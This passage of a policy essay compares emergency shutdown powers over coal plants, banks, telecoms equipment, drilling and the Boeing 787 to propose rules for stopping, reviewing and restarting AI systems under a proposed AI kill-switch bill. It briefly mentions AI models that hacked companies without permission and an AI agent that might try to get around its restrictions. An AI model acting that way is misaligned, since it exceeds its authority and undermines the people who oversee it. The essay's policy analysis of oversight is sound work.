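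Eight days before the closing date, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, used a 1935 emergency power, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, to order the plant to stay available for 90 days. His department has renewed the order six times, and the latest renewal runs until 12 February 2027. It has issued more than forty such orders and extensions for plants around the country since May 2025, according to the law firm Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026).

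The department says the Midwest has too little electricity and too few power stations. Wright credits plants like Campbell with preventing blackouts and probably saving lives, and the latest order cites a report on the severe cold of early 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027* (2026). Environmental groups reply that there is no evidence the grid ever needed the plant to avoid an emergency. News From The States reports that MISO expects to meet demand and keep the required reserves through spring 2027 but worries about rising demand and insufficient new supply. The long-term concern is therefore reasonable, but the evidence for an emergency is weak.

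A federal appeals court took a similar view on 11 September 2026, when it unanimously vacated the first order. The economists Paul Joskow and Richard Schmalensee had joined a think tank in supporting the challengers (*Brief of the Niskanen Center*, 2025). The judges held that the law covers only a risk that calls for immediate action by the department rather than by the states. The department had not specified how severe or likely a shortage was, or when and where it would happen. One document it relied on had found that MISO had adequate resources for peak conditions.

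The department asked the court to reconsider, with support from West Virginia and twelve other states, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*. It issued the seventh order while it waited for an answer. The court refused on 4 December, Goldberg (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order*, but the department can still go to the Supreme Court.

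The plant has stayed open because the ruling concerned the first order, which had expired a year earlier. Each order lasts only 90 days, and the court ruled nearly sixteen months after the department issued that one. An authority can therefore lose in court and still get most of what it wanted by replacing each order before judges can review it.

Consumers Energy put the net cost of compliance at $259 million up to 30 June 2026, or about $640,000 a day. *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order* (Walton, 2026) reports that the total had passed $300 million by November. Canary Media reports a figure of $43 million from the company's lawyer, but this probably covers only the first order, for which the company's accounts show a cost of $42 million. Federal regulators agreed to spread the cost across customers in eleven states and one Canadian province, a decision Michigan is contesting. Each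 household's share is small, so few customers have a reason to fight the orders, as Olson would have predicted.

Closing Campbell was expected to save customers about $600 million by 2040. In the earlier model, the removal cost S was below zero, so even an authority that gave it too much weight should have let the plant close. Wright's order to keep the plant open came weeks after the president had announced measures to support the coal industry. A good fallback removes an honest official's reason to hesitate, but it has much less effect on an official who wants to keep the system for another purpose. Campbell's fallback did help the order's challengers, who could show the court that state regulators and the grid operator had both checked it.

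Earlier orders under the same law show what a narrower exemption could look like. According to Nessel, the department had used it only three times before 2025 to delay a plant's retirement, each time at the request of a public body or grid operator:

- In 2005 a plant in Virginia announced that it would close abruptly after breaching its air permit. A national laboratory confirmed that downtown Washington might lose power without it. The department ordered the plant to run only when one or both of the main lines into the city were out of service.
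- In 2017 an Oklahoma plant had to retire one generator while lightning damage had disabled the second and floods had delayed the third. The department kept the old generator available for 90 days or until either of the others was working, whichever came first.

In both cases someone had identified exactly what was missing, and the exemption covered little more than that gap.

### Plans for letting a large bank fail

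In 2008 governments rescued large banks because closing them would have stopped payments and lending that whole economies relied on. Regulators have since required such banks to write resolution plans, or living wills, which set out how a bank could fail while its essential services continued. In a common version, the authorities take control over a weekend, wipe out the shareholders and turn some of the bank's bonds into new shares, so that the bondholders absorb the losses. The branches and payment systems open as usual on Monday.

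A plan of this kind provides a fallback for the bank's services, and it should also make it credible that the bank could be allowed to fail. If investors expect a rescue, they will lend to a large bank at low interest rates however risky it is. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing in a year, and its bondholders would lose half their money if it did. With no chance of a rescue, they should demand about 1% in extra interest. If they think a rescue is 60% likely, 0.4% is enough. So if banks have to pay more interest for the same level of risk, that is a sign that investors expect fewer rescues.

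In *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"* (2018), Nicola Cetorelli and James Traina found that requiring US banks to write living wills raised their cost of capital by about 0.22 percentage points a year, and by more at the banks that mattered most to the financial system. They compared these banks with a weighted combination of banks that did not have to write living wills. In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu found that the chance of a rescue implied by market prices had fallen substantially for the largest US banks since 2008.

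These estimates suggest that the plans, together with other reforms, changed expectations. But the effect of the plans is hard to separate from that of the stricter capital rules of the same period, and investors may be wrong about whether a rescue would happen. In 2016 regulators judged that the plans of five of the eight largest US banks were not credible and told those banks to revise them.

### Why Switzerland did not use the plan for Credit Suisse

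Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, lost its customers' trust after years of scandals and losses. They withdrew about 110 billion Swiss francs in the last quarter of 2022, and withdrawals surged again in March 2023, days after Silicon Valley Bank failed. The Swiss authorities had a resolution plan and the documents to carry it out, but on 19 March they instead arranged for UBS, a larger rival, to buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs. The state guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of UBS's possible losses and up to 100 billion francs of central bank loans.

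The authorities had several reasons to avoid the plan:

- It would have dealt with a shortage of capital, but on paper Credit Suisse still had enough. Its immediate problem was withdrawals, and nobody could be sure that customers would return to a bank whose bondholders had just lost money.
- Swiss law did not yet provide for a state guarantee of emergency loans to a failing bank, so the government had to create one by decree that week.
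- Investors around the world held the bonds, and converting them into shares might have broken US securities law.
- Markets were already nervous. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, argued that the plan was legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage.

The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, reviewed the episode later that year and concluded that the plan had been a workable alternative. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry credited the authorities with preventing a global financial crisis, according to Swissinfo's *Parliamentary inquiry on Credit Suisse collapse blames mismanagement*. But it found that they could have intervened in autumn 2022 if they had shared information better. According to finews.asia's *The PUK's Recommendations*, the inquiry also criticised the emergency planning for focusing too much on Switzerland and called for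 plans that allow for a bank's international links.

The officials' fear was probably sincere, and nobody could refute it, because no country had used such a plan on a bank of this kind. But the plan was unready partly because nobody had finished preparing it. The government had proposed a law on guaranteed loans a year earlier, and lawyers could have settled the American question in advance.

Taxpayers lost nothing in the end, since UBS paid fees for the guarantees and gave them up in August 2023. Holders of one risky type of bond lost about 16 billion francs, but holders of the ordinary bonds that the plan would have turned into shares lost nothing. Investors in other large banks could reasonably conclude that a rescue was still possible.

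The merger also left Switzerland without a substitute for the merged bank. The inquiry noted, in a passage quoted on niepelt.ch, that the country now has only one global bank of this importance and that no Swiss rival is large enough to buy it. Similarly, if an authority shut down one leading AI model and its customers moved permanently to the only good alternative, the second model would be much harder to stop.

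### Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment

US officials regarded network equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE as a spying risk. Many small American telephone companies had bought it because it was cheap. A 2020 law set up a programme to pay such companies to remove and replace it, which telecoms engineers call "rip and replace".

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, initially collected cost estimates of about $1.8 billion, and Congress provided $1.9 billion. By 2022 the costs approved by the FCC had risen to $4.98 billion, partly because Congress had decided to admit larger companies to the programme. The FCC could therefore pay only about 39.5% of each claim. A company with approved costs of $40 million would receive $15.8 million and have to find the other $24.2 million itself, or wait.

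Many companies waited to replace their equipment. The law gave each company a year to finish after its first payment, but the FCC repeatedly granted six-month extensions because money, equipment and tower crews were in short supply. Congress did not let the FCC borrow the remaining $3.08 billion until December 2024, four years after the first appropriation. Until a company finished the work, equipment that the government considered dangerous could keep carrying calls.

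The lack of a working substitute was a real constraint here. Other manufacturers sold suitable equipment, but a rural company that switched off an antenna before the new one worked would cut off its customers' emergency calls. The head of the FCC warned Congress that some networks might have to shut down. The companies mostly accepted the removal and lobbied for money to pay for it. Congress ordered the removal but provided two-fifths of the cost, which caused much the same delay as a regulator's forbearance.

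A government that told thousands of hospitals and small firms to remove an AI model might get a similar result. Software is usually faster to replace than antennas, so the delay should be shorter, but the hospitals and firms would all need staff to rebuild and test their systems at the same time.

### Payment, testing and timing

In these cases the public or customers bore most of the cost or risk of preparing too late. Californians are paying to keep Diablo Canyon open, and Midwestern households face the bill for Campbell although Consumers Energy had already bought a replacement. The Swiss state carried a large risk for UBS. Collecting the money while the old system is still earning revenue would be fairer, and probably faster. US reactor owners already have to set money aside to dismantle their plants. A levy on a widely used AI system could pay for fallbacks in the same way, provided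 the developer did not control how they were built.

Testing a substitute seems to matter as much as money. The Dutch reduced Groningen's output over ten years, checking each winter that the blended gas was enough before they cut further. The Swiss plan could be tried only all at once, during a crisis weekend. The twelve hospitals could likewise move a tenth of their prescription checks to the fallback, then a quarter, then half. If the fallback failed at a quarter, they would know how much of the manager's warning was true.

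Campbell is still running, although it was the only one of these operations whose substitute was largely in place before the date set for closure. A ready substitute therefore doesn't guarantee a closure, but without one, even officials who wanted to act had to wait or pay heavily. A shutdown law could require an independent body to certify a fallback before customers come to depend on an AI system. Anyone who later wanted to delay a shutdown would have to name a service that the fallback could not provide. The delay would end once the fallback could provide that service, as under the Oklahoma order.

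## Wrongful shutdowns, review and the decision to switch back on

Triggers, independent agencies and fallbacks all make it easier to stop an AI system, including a safe one. An authority that beneficiaries cannot pressure may also be hard for anyone to correct. It could switch off a useful system because it misread a test, its officials feared blame, or the government disliked the developer.

### The case against a government kill switch

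In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that officials are unlikely to act fast enough to stop a cyberattack and far more likely to misuse the power. Thierer considers a government switch over any information technology a threat to free speech. The sponsors of a 2010 "internet kill switch" proposal dropped it partly because of this fear and because central control would have created a single point of failure. Thierer also expects companies to settle for the government's minimum standard instead of competing on safety, and to lose ground to Chinese rivals that American law cannot reach.

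Critics have a real example in the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which Rozenshtein described as a letter without standards, based on disputed facts and personality conflicts. The order could have kept Anthropic's foreign employees from helping to repair the fault.

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) reply that the danger is already here. In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu points to AI models that have hacked companies without permission. This answers the objection that the bill is unnecessary, but not the objection that officials would misuse it.

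The government stopped two models in June without any shutdown law, so rejecting H.R. 9917 would not remove its power to do so. A law could at least attach conditions to that power. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a procedure, and Dario Amodei had asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" days before the June order. However, the bill would leave export controls unchanged, so an administration could still choose whichever power had fewer safeguards.

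The June order is also weak evidence against insulation, because the president could have dismissed the commerce secretary who signed it. If politics did influence the order, an official with removal protection would have been better able to refuse. Honest mistakes are a stronger objection, because insulation does nothing to correct them.

### Two kinds of error

An authority can stop a safe system or leave a dangerous one running. Perez argues that the law has to consider both risks together, since measures against one can increase the other.

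Suppose an authority tests 1,000 AI systems, of which 10 are dangerous. The test flags 9 of these, but its false alarm rate is 10%, so it also flags 99 of the 990 safe systems. Only 9 of the 108 flagged systems are dangerous. As in the earlier model, stopping a system costs society $12 million, and a dangerous system left running does $200 million of harm.

A flagged system has a one in twelve chance of being dangerous, so leaving it on costs about $17 million on average. Removing it costs $12 million, so an authority under no pressure will stop all 108 flagged systems. An authority that counts the removal cost twice will stop none, because $24 million is more than the expected cost of leaving a system on.

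| Authority | Safe systems stopped | Dangerous systems left running | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressured | 0 | 10 | $2.0 billion |
| Insulated | 99 | 1 | $1.5 billion |
| Insulated, with quick review | 99, of which 66 only briefly | 2 | $1.0 billion |

Insulation is worthwhile here even though eleven out of twelve shutdowns turn out to be unnecessary. If the false alarm rate were 20%, it would not be, because the test would flag 198 safe systems and stopping every flagged system would bring the total cost to about $2.7 billion, more than if the authority had done nothing. With these numbers, insulation is worthwhile only if the false alarm rate is below about 14%. An authority that knew its test was worse than that would ignore the flags, but one that overrated the test or feared blame might act on them, and insulation would shield that mistake from outside pressure to correct it.

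The last row of the table adds a review of each stopped system within days, so the ones reviewers release cost society only $2 million each. Reviewers release 66 of the 99 safe systems and, by mistake, one dangerous one. The total cost falls by almost a third. Lobbying could also have freed 66 systems, but it would have freed those with the best lobbyists, whether or not they were safe.

### Accountability and pressure

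Accountability means that officials must justify a decision to someone who can overrule it or penalise them for deciding badly, while pressure means that someone can make them suffer for the decision even if it was right. A judge who cancels a shutdown after reading the developer's test results is holding the authority to account, but a minister who cancels it to please the developer is giving way to pressure. One way to tell them apart is to ask if a small company with the same evidence and no political connections would have got the same result.

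An authority can therefore be well insulated and still accountable. For example, a court can cancel a commission's order even if the president is barred from dismissing the commissioners because the order is unpopular.

### Review under H.R. 9917

Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, a company would have 48 hours after a shutdown order to ask the homeland security secretary to reconsider. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to review it.

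Keeping the system off during the petition is sensible, since otherwise a company could defeat an emergency order just by filing one. But the first reviewer would be the official who had just issued the order. The appeals court would be more independent, but the bill gives it no deadline, and the same court ruled on the first Campbell coal plant order only long after that order had expired. A company could ask the judges to suspend a shutdown while they considered the case, though they might hesitate if the government's evidence was secret and highly technical.

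The bill gives these rights only to the company. It offers no similar procedure to a hospital that has lost its prescription checker, or to people who believe the secretary has lifted an order too soon.

The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for switching the system back on. It requires an audit of whether the company has obeyed the order, but not of whether it has repaired the system. A secretary could leave a repaired system off indefinitely, or allow a dangerous one back on the next day.

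### The 2010 deepwater drilling moratorium

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and oil poured from the well for almost three months. On 28 May the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, suspended drilling of new deepwater wells for six months, which halted work on 33 rigs. The government's *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010) explained that officials needed time to determine whether and how such drilling could continue safely.

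Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply ships for the rigs, sued along with about 40 other companies. On 22 June a federal judge issued an injunction that barred the government from enforcing the moratorium. The judge, Feldman (2010), in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*, found several faults:

- The safety report behind the moratorium discussed wells in more than 1,000 feet of water, but the ban began at 500 feet.
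- The report did not analyse the danger from the 33 rigs, most of which had passed an inspection since the explosion.
- Nothing suggested that Salazar had considered suspending individual rigs until they met new safety rules.
- The report implied that outside experts had endorsed its recommendations, but officials had added the blanket moratorium after the experts' review, and most of them disagreed with it.

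Feldman asked whether all airplanes were a danger because one was. The environmental lawyer David Guest used the same comparison to defend the moratorium, arguing in Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf* that if a 747 crashed, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew why. Who was right depends on what the rigs had in common. Aircraft of one model share a design, whereas many companies operated the rigs. But in one study before the court, the blades meant to cut the drill pipe in an emergency had failed on three of the six rigs tested, so the weakness may not have been confined to one rig. An AI authority would face a similar question if it found a fault in one model and other developers had built theirs similarly.

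The injunction did little to restart drilling. Salazar announced the same day that he would issue a new order. Six days later one of his officials told the industry that a second moratorium was coming, which an oil executive took as a warning not to spend money on resuming work. On 12 July Salazar replaced the first moratorium with another of the same scope, with a fuller explanation and more evidence. He lifted it on 12 October, a few weeks early.

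Reviewers can make mistakes too. Feldman later held the Interior Department in contempt of court and awarded the companies about $530,000 in costs and legal fees, but an appeals court reversed this by two votes to one. Writing for the majority in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*, Southwick (2013) reasoned that the injunction had faulted only the government's explanation and had not forbidden a new moratorium, or even an identical one. The dissenting judge feared that the reversal would encourage others to evade court orders. But a law professor writing in Legal Planet's *Fifth Circuit reverses Gulf of Mexico moratorium contempt ruling* (2012) had called the contempt finding "beyond the pale".

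Review exposed the misleading claim about the experts and forced the government to explain itself properly. But it could not settle how dangerous the rigs were, or make companies confident enough to start drilling during a legal fight. The companies had also argued that the law did not allow such a broad suspension, but the court never decided whether it did. Southwick noted that an injunction on that ground would have made it a very different case.

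The moratorium's economic effect is disputed. The economist Joseph Mason predicted the loss of more than 19,500 jobs, and the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, promoted his figure in API's *New Study* (2010). The government expected 8,000 to 12,000 job losses. Perez cites a later article that put the loss at roughly 60,000 jobs and found that deepwater permits fell by about 71%. Rigs left the Gulf, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

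Yet *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (Aldy, 2014) found a net increase in jobs and wages in Louisiana's coastal parishes, particularly those most dependent on oil. Aldy measured the combined effects of the spill and the moratorium, so clean-up work may have offset losses from the halt in drilling. Predictions of regional disaster were probably too gloomy, but some companies could still have suffered badly. A broad AI shutdown could have similarly uneven effects, and customers who left during it might not return.

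### Five ways to correct an authority

| Safeguard | Who can use it | When it takes effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Anyone | At once | Officials can write reasons to fit the decision |
| Legislative hearings | Witnesses whom legislators invite | After weeks or months | Organised groups supply most of the witnesses |
| Court review with a deadline | Usually the company | By the deadline | The authority may reissue the order |
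| Expiry unless renewed | Nobody has to act | On the expiry date | Renewal can become routine |
| Compensation | Anyone who can prove a loss | After the shutdown | The authority may become too cautious |

The other safeguards work better when the authority publishes its reasons, because judges and legislators need something to examine. But some evidence is dangerous to publish, such as a working method of bypassing a model's safeguards. The authority could publish a summary and show the full evidence to the court and independent testers.

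A Senate committee held three hearings on the drilling moratorium. At the first two, according to *Senate Hearing 111-1172*, the committee heard from dozens of small business owners, the Chamber of Commerce, economists and others. At the third, in September, the administration presented its estimate of the economic damage. The hearings put useful information on the record, but they were better suited to people who had already lost money than to the unknown people a second blowout might harm. They also came too late to correct a mistaken emergency order.

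If a shutdown order expires, the authority must justify renewing it even if nobody sues. Perez notes that the Clean Air Act lets the US environmental regulator order a polluter to stop for up to sixty days when going to court first is not practicable. The repeated Campbell orders show why a renewal should require fresh evidence, and someone other than the authority should judge whether it is fresh. However, an expiry date could also let a dangerous system return unrepaired. A law could avoid this by using two kinds of order. The first would last perhaps thirty days and require only strong suspicion of a fault. If an independent reviewer then confirmed the fault, a second order would keep the system off until the developer repaired it.

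Compensation would reduce the losses from a mistake and give beneficiaries less reason to fight a shutdown. In the earlier example, full compensation for the 99 safe systems would cost about $1.2 billion. An authority that had to pay this from its own budget would hardly dare to act, so the money would have to come from general taxation or a levy on the industry. Payments to developers could also reward careless testing. It would be safer to pay customers first, and to pay a developer only if it had cooperated and not caused the false alarm.

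### Why pressure moves to reopening

Once a system is off, its beneficiaries need a decision to turn it back on, so delay no longer helps them. Their losses, previously only forecast, are now real and grow every day. The developer can also offer a repair, which an official can accept more easily than a plea to ignore the danger.

The authority may make the opposite mistake and keep a repaired system off for too long. If it switches the system back on and someone is hurt, people will know who approved the decision. The harm from waiting may be less obvious, especially once customers have moved to a worse substitute and stopped complaining.

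Someone also has to look after the system while it is off. In July 2013 a railway engineer parked an oil train on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. Firefighters shut down its locomotive to deal with a fire, so nothing maintained the pressure in the air brakes. The train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Perez uses the disaster to show that rules must cover the state in which a stopped system is left. H.R. 9917 would require a company to preserve a stopped model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. That would help investigators and make it possible to switch the model back on later, but the company would also have to prevent anyone from stealing the weights or secretly running them.

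### The Boeing 787 and the terms of return

In January 2013 a battery caught fire in a Boeing 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan because of a smoking battery, and the FAA grounded the model. Perez notes that the FAA set no return date and did not wait for the accident investigation, as with its later 737 MAX order. Each aircraft could fly again once its operator had modified the battery system using a method the FAA had approved.

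Boeing added insulation between the battery's cells, enclosed the battery in a steel box and fitted a pipe to carry smoke out of the aircraft. The FAA approved the changes and flights resumed in April, although investigators did not publish their final report on the Boston fire until late 2014. In January 2014 a cell failed in a modified 787 on the ground in Tokyo, and the new design contained the damage.

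The FAA required protection against a battery failure without waiting to learn exactly why the batteries had failed. This approach could suit AI, because developers often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does. They might instead show that new restrictions prevent the behaviour from causing harm. Unlike a battery, however, a capable AI agent might try to get around its restrictions, so testers would have to try to defeat them, not just check that they work in normal use.

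A rule for switching a system back on must state who certifies the repair, what evidence they need, and whether the system returns in stages. For the twelve hospitals, the developer should explain the repair but not certify it. The officials who ordered the shutdown may be reluctant to admit a mistake, so pharmacists from another hospital network could run the test and publish the result.

The evidence could be the larger test described earlier, with new prescriptions. A model with twice the acceptable error rate has about a 4% chance of passing that test on a single attempt, but about a one in three chance of passing at least once if the developer can submit it ten times. The rule should therefore limit the number of attempts and require the developer to show what it has changed before each one.

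Mechanics had to modify each 787 separately, but a developer can restore software to every customer at once. An AI rule therefore has to require a staged return, as the Commerce Department did with Mythos in June 2026. The prescription checker could return to one hospital for two weeks, then to four, then to all twelve. Pharmacists would keep checking its work, and a new run of errors would trigger another shutdown.

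The authority also needs a deadline for testing a proposed repair, or it could keep a system off by not answering. If it missed the deadline, the system should not restart automatically, because the developer could then get a restart by swamping the testers with paperwork. A court could instead order the authority to decide by a certain day, without telling it what to decide.
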